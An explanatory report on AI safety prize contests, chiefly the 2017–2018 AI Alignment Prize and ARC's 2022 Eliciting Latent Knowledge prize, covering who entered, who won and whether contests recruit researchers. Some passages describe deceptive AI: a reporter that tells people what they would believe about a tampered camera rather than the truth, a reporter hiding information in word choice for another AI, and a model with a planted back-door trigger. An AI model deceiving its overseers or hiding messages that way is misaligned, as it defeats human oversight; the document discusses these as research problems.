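# Who enters AI safety contests, and whether the contests recruit people into the field

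## What AI safety contests are and how to tell whether they recruit

AI safety contests are open calls that award prizes for work meant to make AI systems safer or better understood. Many organisers hope to bring new researchers into the field as well as new ideas. This makes the contests a kind of field-building, which is work meant to increase the number or quality of people in a research field.

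The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), uses "AI safety" for any work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, whether technical research or policy. Alignment research is the technical work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and a system can learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour in other situations. For example, if the coin in a game is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, an agent may learn to run right and will ignore the coin once someone moves it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Researchers have also not yet solved the shutdown problem, which is how to build a highly capable system that will let people switch it off. They call a system's willingness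 to accept such correction "corrigibility".

### Forms of contest

Contests take four main forms. In a research-proposal contest, entrants propose an approach to an open problem and a panel of researchers judges it. AI Alignment Awards, which offered prizes of up to $100,000, ran one on goal misgeneralisation and another on the shutdown problem. In an explanatory-writing contest, entrants make other people's published research easier to follow, a task known in the field as distillation.

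Scored machine-learning competitions need less judgement, because the organiser supplies a model or a dataset and a way of checking the answer. *AI safety prizes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a $50,000 competition in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged people to find the hidden trigger for a back door planted in a model. Weekend hackathons are the shortest contests. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) was open to anyone and gave entrants from 6 to 8 November to study what goes wrong when AI agents negotiate, trade and share tools, and to submit a written report.

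AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition*, a contest similar to these four, offered $10,000 in 2026 for practical tools to monitor AI harms and evaluate systems in African settings. Prizes for existing work don't meet the definition because nobody enters them. For example, in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) describes giving $27,000 and then $48,000 to about two dozen researchers whose papers he already admired.

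Six contests or contest series from 2017 to 2026 are documented well enough to examine: the AI Alignment Prize, the prize for Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a contest in which students explained alignment research, the AI Alignment Awards, a series of competitions for machine-learning practitioners, and Apart Research's hackathons.

### Buying ideas and finding people

One reason to hold a contest is to buy ideas. A funder that gives a grant pays for research in advance and has to guess who will succeed, whereas a prize is paid afterwards, and only for work that turned out well. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, announced an essay contest of this sort for early 2023, similar in spirit to an earlier competition that invited people to challenge a funder's basic assumptions about AI. Such a funder wants a good argument, and gets it even if the winner is a professor who writes the essay over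 a weekend and then returns to other work.

The other reason to run a contest is to find people. AI Alignment Awards hoped its contests would find people who could become promising safety researchers, raise awareness of the problems, and make progress on them. It called people who had never done alignment research its "main target audience", and told them it did not expect newcomers to produce a full solution. This implies that it was looking at least partly for evidence of talent. ALTER, a research organisation, combined the two purposes more directly by offering a $50,000 prize for contributions to one mathematical approach to alignment, with the possibility of a research post for the winner.

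A contest can easily succeed at buying ideas and fail at recruiting people, or the reverse. If an established researcher wins with a real advance, the sponsor has bought an idea but the field has gained no one. If a physics student loses with a fatally flawed proposal, but becomes absorbed in the problem and takes a research job two years later, the contest has recruited someone without producing a useful idea. The two goals can also lead to different choices of winner. A sponsor buying ideas should pay for the best entry whoever wrote it, while a sponsor looking for people might reasonably prefer a slightly worse entry from someone unknown. Harms made a similar choice, though without an open call, when he passed over Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and several other founders of the subject because the money would do more for scientists who had not yet "made it".

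### Whom an open contest should favour

People who expect contests to recruit usually argue that ordinary hiring misses capable people. *AI safety prizes* argues that prizes suit problems where nobody can predict the winner, and that applicants often know things about their own ability that they cannot credibly show on a form. Challenge Works (2026), which designs innovation prizes, says that naming the goal and leaving the method open lowers barriers and attracts unusual entrants. Dan Oblinger, commenting on a safety competition, suspected that for every researcher with full-time funding, there were ten qualified people with ideas to contribute who would never get it. That ratio is a guess, but some evidence suggests that the field's gatekeepers misjudge people. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues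 early on and again in retrospect. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". But if experienced researchers misjudge juniors they know, contest judges may also misjudge strangers.

The rival expectation is that judges will reward people who already know the field's problems and vocabulary. Entrants who proposed a solution in the shutdown contest had to explain how it met the core challenges in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, and where it might fail. Someone who has argued about that paper for years has a large advantage over a clever person who has just discovered it. A team planning an alignment "talent search contest" saw this difficulty and, in *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, offered money for a framing of the alignment problem that bright students without a machine-learning background could follow.

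Both expectations allow for many newcomers among the entrants, but they differ on who wins. The form of the contest should affect this. In a contest to find a hidden trigger, an entrant either finds it or does not, and finding it does not require knowing what alignment researchers consider a serious proposal. Prizes for open-ended proposals depend far more on what the judges consider progress, so already being in the field should help most there. Even if experienced people repeatedly won these prizes, that would not show that the judges were biased, because the experienced entrants may have submitted better work.

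### Insiders, hobbyists and newcomers

Testing whether contests recruit people into AI safety requires sorting entrants into fixed categories. An insider is an entrant who, at the deadline, held a job, grant or degree place mainly for work on AI safety. A person one week into a safety job is an insider even if they have published nothing. A hobbyist held no such job, grant or place but had made some AI safety work public before the contest, such as a paper, forum post or code. A newcomer had no such position and no public work.

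A doctoral student in physics who works on alignment at night is not an insider, however many hours that work takes, because the doctoral position is in physics. The student is a hobbyist if they have written a few forum posts about alignment, and a newcomer if they have only private notes. Calling the student a newcomer understates what they know, but outsiders can't check private reading.

An engineer who works on making products faster at an AI lab is harder to classify. The lab may have a famous safety team, but the engineer doesn't work on safety, and so counts as a newcomer if they have no public safety work. With one old safety paper, the same engineer would count as a hobbyist. Either way, the engineer may already know safety researchers at the lab and could perhaps join their team without entering a contest. A win by this engineer is therefore weaker evidence that open entry reaches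 overlooked talent than a win by a schoolteacher, so a careful account will give the winner's employer as well as the label.

### What to measure

To tell whether a contest recruits people into AI safety, we need to know who entered, who won, and how the winners' later careers compare with what they would have done without the contest. The following numbers are invented. "In the field" means working mainly on AI safety two years after the contest.

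| | Entrants | Winners | Winners in the field after two years | Of these, in the field even without the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hobbyists | 30 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Newcomers | 60 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Newcomers made up 60 per cent of entrants, but only one in thirty of them won something, compared with four in ten insiders. The contest recruited one person, though an organiser could truthfully announce that eight of the ten winners now work in AI safety. Four of those eight already worked in the field, and three were hobbyists on their way in.

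That one person is the contest's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The other seven careers come from a selection effect, meaning that the contest picked people who would have done well anyway. A contest that is better at spotting talent will have a stronger selection effect, and so more impressive alumni, even if it changes nobody's plans. Leaving out the insiders makes the count more accurate, but it still gives four recruits when there was only one.

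BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* gives a real example of the same arithmetic, though for a course rather than a contest. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, accepted 342 people in 2022 and judged that 18 of them already worked in the field. By 2024 the number was 123. Of the 105 extra people, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work on AI safety. BlueDot credited the course with changing the direction of the remaining 20, or most of them. The total of 123 was therefore about six times the number of careers BlueDot thought it had redirected. Even the estimate of 20 is based on BlueDot's reading of old application forms and a survey, with no comparison group. 80,000 Hours discounts BlueDot's later results in a similar way. Nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni now have full-time safety roles, which amounts to nearly 100 careers on the assumption that the courses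 made each of them about 10 per cent more likely to join.

Nobody can observe the last column of the invented table in real life, but Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist writing about fellowships and courses, proposes estimating it by comparing applicants just above a cutoff with those just below it. The two groups are probably much alike, so if many more of the accepted applicants work full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, acceptance probably made the difference. The same comparison would work for a contest whose judges scored every entry. If seven of the ten entrants just below the prize line also ended up in the field, winning added about one career. With groups of ten, however, a gap of one person could easily be chance, so an evaluator would have to pool many contests to draw a firm conclusion.

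Comparing winners with entrants who narrowly lost measures the effect of winning but not of entering, because both groups read the problem, spent days or weeks on it and perhaps met other entrants. In such a study, a physics student who lost and then moved into AI safety would count against the contest, even if entering prompted the move.

A count of recruits can understate or overstate what a contest adds to the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship, replied to Thomas-Walters that his programme aims mainly to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have arrived eventually. By that standard, a contest that brings someone in a year early adds a year of work, which a single count after three years would miss. But Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if someone equally good would not otherwise have filled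 the post. None of the programmes she examined had published anything on that question.

### What organisers leave out

Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including Apart Research. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Some evaluations may be private. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has investigated the impact of MATS in detail but has not shared the results. Chris Clay assembled more than 600 profiles for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* but left open what share of the fellows would have entered the field anyway.

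The gaps in contest data begin at registration. Apart Research asks people who sign up for its November 2026 hackathon how much AI safety experience they have, on a scale from none to published work, but answering is optional, as is naming a current job. It requires LinkedIn and Google Scholar profiles from anyone who has them, so someone could trace many entrants later, whether or not they won. BlueDot's figures suggest that contests should also require entrants to say what they plan to do next. Without an answer given beforehand, no one could have told the 85 people already heading for the field from the 20 who were not.

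### The size of the field

A handful of recruits matters more if the field is small. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on AI safety in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is confident that the figure for misalignment alone is "thousands rather than tens of thousands". The estimates differ partly because people define the field differently. Parmy Olson made a narrower count for her 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. She found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column.

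So one recruit enlarged the field by two or three per cent in 2017, but by at most a tenth of one per cent in 2025. Contests now also compete with much larger fellowship programmes. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours.

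## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2018

In November 2017, when a few dozen people worked full-time on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev offered $5,000 for new ideas about alignment, without the backing of any organisation. Both wrote for LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of the subject. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, funded the prize and had the final say on the winners.

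Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, asked for work that first appeared online during the two-month contest and contained novel ideas about aligning AI systems smarter than humans. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length, and teams could enter. General AI research and research on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems didn't qualify. Entrants who finished early might get comments and could revise before the deadline.

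The organisers wanted more and better work and did not mind who did it. One reader who worked in alignment research wondered whether to leave the contest to others, and was told to enter because the prize was not meant to exclude experts. Another reader asked what an amateur could hope to add if professionals were entering. Christiano seems to have hoped for outsiders too. In *AI alignment topics*, a list of the work he wanted to fund, he expected the money to go either to topics outside the usual research in machine learning or to "researchers with unusual backgrounds".

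Outsiders entered too, and their entries appeared in the same thread as those of salaried alignment researchers. One person revived a blog after four years without posts to take part. Another had heard the 2015 corrigibility paper recommended in a talk as a starting point, and tried to generalise the paper's method in a draft they sent in. A third proposed raising AI agents in a simulated world and releasing the best-behaved ones into the real one.

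Slepnev sent comments to many first-round entrants and kept making the same criticism, which he set out in *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* (2018). Proposals often relied on ingredients such as empathy, respect or desire. People feel they understand these things, but nobody understands them well enough to build them into a machine, so a design that starts from them assumes what it has to explain. He thought training a neural network to imitate human values doesn't solve the problem, because an imitation can pass many tests and still go wrong later. He suggested telling contestants to advance understanding "by one inch" instead of trying to solve alignment in one go.

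One contestant disagreed, arguing that software architects often sketch a whole system from parts they cannot yet build, to find out which parts matter most. The contestant suggested that a contest might suit such sketches because journals tend not to publish them. Slepnev replied that fundamental science was a better model than software. People already in the field probably knew that an entry built on "empathy" would fail, but some newcomers learned this from Slepnev's email, in a few cases after the deadline.

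### Four rounds

The first round went better than the organisers had expected. It drew over 40 entries, and Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) tripled the prize money to $15,000. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) paid $15,000 again in the second round, although they had planned to pay $10,000. The number of entries then fell sharply.

| Round | Dates | Entries | Prizes | Paid | Paid per entry |
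|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | about $375 |
| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | about $405 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | about $833 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | | about 99 | 17 | $60,000 | about $606 |

The LessWrong wiki page gives the total as $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds also add up to $60,000, so the lower figure is probably an addition error.

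Part of the fall may come from how the organisers counted. They reported 37 entries in the second round but 12 participants in the third, and one participant could send in several pieces. For the fourth round they asked each participant for a single entry. The number of participants may therefore have fallen less steeply than the figures in the table, though the organisers did not say how many people had sent in the 37 entries. They still treated the drop as real. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), reporting the third round's results, thought that two and a half months might be too short, and kept the fourth round, which drew ten entries, open for five and a half.

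One reader argued that the decline should correct itself, because fewer entries mean a better chance of winning. The chance rose from about one in seven in the first round to two in five in the fourth, and the average payment per entry rose fivefold, but entries did not recover. Slepnev thought that nobody does good safety work for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was the stronger attraction, and that a contest with fewer entrants has less prestige, which drives away still more people. The figures fit his account better, although entrants in the last round could not have known how few rivals they would have.

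### Who won

Fourteen people shared the 17 prizes. The organisers gave the winners' affiliations only for the first two rounds. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit in Berkeley that focused at the time on the mathematics of alignment. The Foundational Research Institute studied how to prevent large-scale future suffering, including suffering that AI might cause. The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre at Oxford.

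| Winner | Position at the time | Rounds | Prize money | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | 1, 2, 4 | $9,000, plus $7,500 shared with Demski | Insider |
| Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI | 1, 2, 3 | $11,500 | Insider |
| Alexander Turner | Doctoral student | 3, 4 | $10,000 | Hobbyist or newcomer, then insider |
| Tom Everitt | Australian National University and DeepMind | 2 | $5,000 shared with Hutter | Insider |
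| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | 2 | Shared with Everitt | Hobbyist |
| Stuart Armstrong | Future of Humanity Institute | 2 | $3,000 | Insider |
| Tobias Baumann | Foundational Research Institute | 1 | $2,000 | Insider |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Foundational Research Institute | 1 | $2,000 | Insider |
| Abram Demski | MIRI | 4 | Shared with Garrabrant | Insider |
| Ryan Carey | Not stated | 4 | $2,500 | Probably insider |
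| Wei Dai | Independent | 4 | $2,500 | Hobbyist |
| John Maxwell | Unaffiliated | 1 | $2,000 | Hobbyist or newcomer |
| Alex Mennen | Unaffiliated | 1 | $2,000 | Hobbyist or newcomer |
| Alex Zhu | Unaffiliated | 2 | $1,000 | Hobbyist or newcomer |

Hutter counts as a hobbyist only because his professorship was in the general theory of intelligent agents rather than in AI safety. Dai had discussed AI safety in public for years without holding a job in it. Carey was probably an insider, since he had already worked on corrigibility with MIRI. The organisers listed Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu as unaffiliated, but that doesn't show how much each had already published on AI safety. Mennen was already familiar with the subject, and he traced one of his winning ideas to AI Summer Fellows, a programme he had attended in 2017.

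Insiders won four of the six prizes in the first round. Over all four rounds, even without counting Turner, they won or shared 11 of the 17 prizes and $42,500 of the $60,000. Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu received $5,000 between them, and none of them won again. The three repeat winners, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner, won or shared eight prizes.

Christiano and the organisers paid Maxwell $2,000 for the philosophical ideas around his design for a friendly AI, although they said they "aren't fans" of the overall design. Without a breakdown of the entrants, nobody can say whether insiders also won more often per entry, though the first-round thread makes that likely.

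Eight of the winners already worked in the field, or probably did, including Hutter and Dai, who were established figures. Of the remaining four, Turner went on to a career in AI safety. The organisers did not report what became of Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu. Between one and four of the winners therefore entered the field around the time of the contest.

### Alexander Turner's path into the field

In the spring of 2018 Turner was a doctoral student in Oregon, finishing his coursework and researching the computational design of molecules. He had an idea about AI safety that he called whitelisting, in which an agent may make only the kinds of change to the world that appear on an approved list. A robot crossing a room will steer round a vase if breaking vases is not on the list. The core of the idea came to him within an hour of starting to think about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016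 paper that set out practical research problems. He then worked on it for perhaps five to ten hours a week for a few months, and also thought about it on walks, in the shower and in dull classes.

Turner developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, and extended it as his final project in a statistics course. Demski then commented that the idea had a damning flaw. An agent that objects to every unlisted change may also try to stop other people from making them, a failure Turner called clinginess. Turner worked out an answer on a flight from Amsterdam to Portland. It took about five hours to find, three to formalise and five more to make presentable. He won $2,500 in the third round for the two pieces.

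Turner had decided he would rather be expelled from his university than miss the 2018 CHAI internship, and he found a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety. He was therefore an insider by the fourth round's deadline, though he had no research funding during the school year and spent part of his time as a teaching assistant. His entry that round, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals, which discourages it from doing lasting damage. It won $7,500, and CHAI (2019) announced that a former intern had won the prize. Later that year the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, gave him $30,000 towards a thesis on related problems.

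Turner finished his doctorate in 2022, took a postdoctoral post at CHAI, and later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. *Alex Turner*, a profile from MATS, a fellowship programme where he has mentored new researchers, credits him with proving theorems about when agents seek power. It also lists work with his fellows that introduced steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. According to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), he resigned in 2026 after the company signed a contract that let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for any lawful purpose. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he wrote that the restrictions in Google's contract were even weaker than those in OpenAI's.

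Turner is about as good an alumnus as an organiser looking for talent could hope for, and he has also trained other researchers. But the prize probably did not bring him into the field. He was already working on whitelisting to get the internship, which he pursued at some risk to his degree. The contest may have encouraged him, and a public win may have helped with the grant, but both effects are hard to separate from the ability that won him the prize.

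By 2022 Turner considered attainable utility preservation pointless for aligning very advanced AI, although he still liked the results. The $7,500 was a much better investment in Turner than in his idea.

### What the prize caused people to write

Garrabrant gave the clearest account of work that the prize caused. His first-round entry, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, sorts the ways that optimising a stand-in for a goal can defeat the goal, as when a school raises its test scores by neglecting everything else. It had sat in his drafts for months, about a fifth written. He commented under the results post by Mowshowitz and colleagues that he would probably not have finished it without the contest, and that finishing it got him writing publicly and led to his later posts. When he entered, before anyone had paid him, he thanked the organisers for the push and linked an earlier version so that they could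 see what he had added.

Kosoy thought that without the prize she would probably have written her third-round essay much later or not at all. She disliked publishing anything without a substantial theorem, and the essay was a plain account of why she worked on the problems she did. The organisers valued that plain account because her earlier writing had been hard for outsiders to follow. The essay set out what she called the learning-theoretic research agenda, and ALTER later offered its $50,000 prize for work on the same approach.

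The prize changed what Garrabrant and Kosoy published and when, but it did not recruit either of them into the field, because both already had salaried jobs at MIRI.

Only one person said that the prize had drawn them into alignment work. This person, who had read the first-round results, had begun to put real effort into the subject and was sure that the money was not the reason. The original announcement had made no impression on them, but the list of winners did, possibly because it included someone they had once argued with as an equal on LessWrong. They took the prize as a sign that serious researchers wanted input from "random amateur" members of the forum. An announcement of winners can apparently recruit people who never entered, and a study that tracked only entrants' careers would miss them. It is unknown whether this person stayed with the subject.

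The contest had a weaker or briefer effect on others. One first-round entrant wrote up an idea they had had for several months because of the contest, but won nothing. A forum regular whom an organiser had encouraged by name promised to hurry an essay for the second round, joking that this was the "prize working as intended", but the reading led to nothing and the essay did not appear in time. Another person considered writing more to win the prize money but did no extra work.

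Several entrants placed a high value on having their work read and recognized. Everitt reported that Maxwell had said after the first round that recognition mattered more than the money, and Everitt agreed when he won in the second. A first-round winner wrote that comments engaging with an essay could be almost more rewarding than cash, and urged readers to leave them.

### Rewarding work that would have happened anyway

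A 67-page paper by Everitt and Hutter won first prize in the second round. A reader immediately objected that the paper had clearly been under way before the contest, and saw no point in paying for it if the prize was meant to stimulate work that would not otherwise exist.

The reply evidently came from Christiano, since its author described the prize money as his own. He wanted people who did good alignment work to be able to count on having plenty of money. Paying only for work that would not have happened without the prize would save some of his funds but would do nothing for that goal. It would also give every entrant a reason to pretend that their work depended on the prize, and he already disliked the social pressure on researchers to make such claims. Another commenter agreed that a prize should reward output, even if it would have been produced anyway.

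The critic did not think this settled the case, because a long paper already in progress was so far over the line. An organiser answered that there was no such line in the rules and asked how one might be worded. The critic had no wording to offer and opposed adding a rule at all, fearing that entrants would learn to follow its letter but not its intent. Garrabrant had classified this kind of failure in the previous round's winning essay.

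The argument came up again in January 2019, in the comments on the fourth-round *Announcement* by Mowshowitz and Slepnev, which also closed the prize. One reader had stopped following the prize because the winners increasingly seemed to be established people who would have done the work anyway. In this reader's view, the first round had paid for new research, while later rounds had paid for the best work of the past few months. Two other commenters said they had seen it the same way.

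A member of LessWrong's staff went through the awards, counting 16 of the 17, and could not find a winner with a full-time project outside alignment. Every winner seemed either to work on alignment full-time or to have enough financial support to give it full attention. The staff member had not entered because a winning entry looked like a month's work and there was a website to run. Turner replied that he had developed whitelisting in his spare time, alongside his molecule research and coursework, which disproves the claim that every winner could give alignment full attention. He is a small exception, though, as a doctoral student with five to ten free hours a week, and an engineer with a family and a demanding job might not have had even that much time.

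Another commenter defended paying top researchers, at least for a while, for work they would have done anyway. The commenter argued that a few people produce most of the valuable research, and that those who might join them won't spend months improving until they see a dependable stream of rewards, which could easily take more than a year of prizes. On this view, only someone who believed that alignment was fairly easy and that talent for it was common would expect unknown people to beat the best existing work within about six months. The commenter wanted funders to commit in advance to a long run of prizes, so that someone with an idea needing six months' thought could rely on a reward at the end.

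The AI Alignment Prize could not test this theory, because it ran for only 14 months and the organisers announced each round only after the previous one had finished. The theory is convenient for a funder, who can use it to explain away any early shortage of new talent. But it points to a real weakness in the design, since nobody in November 2017 could have planned a year's work around a prize that existed for two months at a time.

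### Beginners lose heart and the organisers stop

Mowshowitz and Slepnev said they stopped the prize because participation was falling. One commenter worked out from the entry counts that about 30 people had tried early on and then given up, and suggested that the winning entries had discouraged them by looking more polished and productive than anything a beginner could hope to write. The commenter had felt this way during the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only reason to continue, but warned that this experience might not be typical and suggested surveying the entrants.

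Slepnev attributed the early numbers to novelty. Both explanations could be true, and one reader pointed out that they make the last two rounds look less like a failure. Ten or twelve entries might be normal for a small prize once the novelty has worn off.

This reader also suspected that people disliked competing with professionals who already had funding, and proposed splitting the prize in two. One part would be a conventional honour meant to raise the field's prestige. The other would run all year, pay out whenever an entry reached a certain standard, and subtract any salary or grant the author had already received for the work. Garrabrant and Kosoy would then have received little or nothing from the second part, while an unfunded student could have won the full amount.

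Slepnev doubted that more money alone would help. He thought that ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries, a guess relevant to the Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize, which paid out $274,000 in 2022. One commenter still considered the prize a good way to spend money and thought that it mainly required time. Slepnev had suggested stopping because he did not enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause, and had no good idea for making it grow, so the closure does not show that prizes don't work.

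The discussion did persuade Slepnev that money would be better spent on bringing people into the field than on rewarding the best work, and that a competition was probably the wrong way to bring them in. Turner had described thinking about alignment for fun in odd hours, which reminded Slepnev of how he had got into the subject himself. He wrote that beginners need "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", perhaps a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

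Other readers immediately objected to the mentoring half of this plan, saying that most people able to mentor were already doing so and that time they spent on beginners took away from their research. Someone suggested a bonus for mentors whose students won prizes. Another doubted that money could fix the shortage and preferred having mentors take on teams, or borrowing teachers from other fields to teach general research skills. Kosoy offered about four hours a week to newcomers interested in her agenda but did not know how to reach them. Two readers told her to write a post announcing the offer.

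Mowshowitz had promised a post on the lessons of the prize and asked people to pester him if he had not written it within a month, which they did several times. A later reader searched his posts for it without success, and it seems never to have appeared.

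## The prize for Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022

In January 2022 Paul Christiano, who had funded the AI Alignment Prize, launched another contest with more money and a much narrower question. He had left OpenAI and now ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley where he and Mark Xu were the only researchers. ARC offered prizes of up to $50,000 for ideas about a single open problem. It received 197 proposals in about six weeks and paid out $274,000.

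### Getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows even when the people checking its answers cannot tell whether they are true. In ARC's standard example, an AI operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or cover the camera with a picture of the diamond. The predicted video would still look fine, but the AI must in some sense know about the trick, because otherwise it could not have predicted the video.

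The natural remedy is to add a component, called the reporter, that answers questions about what is really happening. People can train it on simple cases in which they know the right answer, but two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates the AI's knowledge honestly. The other gives the answer that a human watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when people misunderstand the situation, as when the camera is misleading. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines asking the second kind of system for a superintelligent insight and hearing that all problems are the fault of the questioner's outgroup. Contestants had to find a training method that would favour the honest reporter.

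### Rules a newcomer could learn

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats this kind of research as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker's world only has to be conceivable, not likely. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine awkward features that such a world might have. In one, the AI can predict what people will mistakenly believe before it has worked out the truth. In another, no later check would reveal that someone had tampered with the camera.

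Entrants played the builder. A proposal did not have to solve the problem to win at least $5,000, but it had to survive every counterexample on the list, so that ARC had to think of something new to break it. When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish a counterexample in the comments, and later entries had to survive that one as well. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

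ARC wrote out its standard objections beforehand, with worked examples of moves and replies, whereas some entrants to the AI Alignment Prize had learned the organisers' main objection only from feedback. ARC also encouraged "dumb questions", offered to say whether a rough outline was on track, and sometimes asked for changes. Viteri resubmitted his entry, *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, with revisions that Xu had requested by email.

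The rules were still hard to learn. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who sat on ARC's board, urged people to enter in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* but warned that most would spend over half their time working them out from an "extremely dense" document. He thought entrants needed some familiarity with machine learning and probably a technical background to do well, but no background in alignment. ARC also said at first that it might close the contest early, which made one reader with other commitments hesitate to put in weeks of spare time that might come to nothing.

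### Why ARC paid for ideas it already had

ARC said a major purpose of the prize was to "provide support for people understanding the problem well enough to start contributing", and that it was not trying to reward only new ideas. An entrant who independently reached an idea ARC's staff had already examined still showed that they could do the work.

Karnofsky wrote more bluntly that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". He said ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. ARC was recruiting at the same time. *ARC is hiring!* sought one or two researchers, with or without research experience. It above all sought people excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples in the ELK report, which made the contest close to a work sample for the job.

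ARC also gave $11,000 to four people who had made proposals before the contest opened: David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit. Someone who had been on LessWrong for about a month when ARC gave them an award said the award made them want to try harder at the problem.

### What people proposed

The first batch closed on 14 January. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 proposals from 25 people and awards of $70,000. Most of the 197 proposals arrived in the following month. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 in total, and nobody received the $50,000. About one proposal in six won a main prize, worth $7,800 on average.

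Slepnev had guessed that multiplying the AI Alignment Prize's money by ten would mostly attract bad entries. ARC's top prize was ten times the $5,000 he had first offered, and the number and quality of the submissions surprised ARC. That counts against his guess, although the published list of failed approaches may have improved the entries as much as the money did.

The most popular approach was to reward the reporter when its answers were useful to a second AI, in the hope that honest answers would be the most useful. *ELK contest submission*, by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, proposed a system in which the part that makes predictions gets information about the world only from the reporter's answers. But a reporter could hide information for the second AI in its choice of words, so its answers could be useful without being honest. ARC thought a reporter could nearly always do this, so it gave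 only honourable mentions to proposals that this strategy defeated.

Better versions stripped out the wording or forced the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC could defeat these proposals only by assuming that the reporter could hide information in claims nobody could check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. They won prizes because that assumption was new. More than half of the people on ARC's final list of winners had used this approach.

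Sam Marks won $20,000 for a different idea, which was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. Suppose a thief repeatedly puts a screen in front of the camera, each time twice as fast as the last. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of video, so a human viewer no longer notices it. An honest reporter would give almost the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened, but a reporter that imitates the viewer would switch from "stolen" to "safe".

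ARC's counterexample was an AI that stores its knowledge in something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply. ARC had found no definition of a small change that avoided the problem.

### Who won

ARC published the winners' names without their affiliations. It referred to eight winners in the first batch but listed only seven people, probably because it counted Jacob Hilton twice.

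| Winner in the first batch | Prize money | Background at the time | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Marks | $20,000 | Doctoral student in pure mathematics at Harvard | Newcomer |
| Jacob Hilton | $10,000, plus $5,000 shared with Mandel | OpenAI researcher who had published on truthful language models | Probably insider |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | $10,000 | Had published with CHAI researchers on inferring human preferences | Probably insider |
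| Scott Viteri | $10,000 | Had already discussed alignment in public | Hobbyist |
| "P" | $10,000 | Anonymous | Unknown |
| Maria Shakhova | $5,000 | Not stated | Unclear |
| Holly Mandel | Shared with Hilton | Not stated | Unclear |

Karnofsky would have won $15,000, but as a board member he was ineligible.

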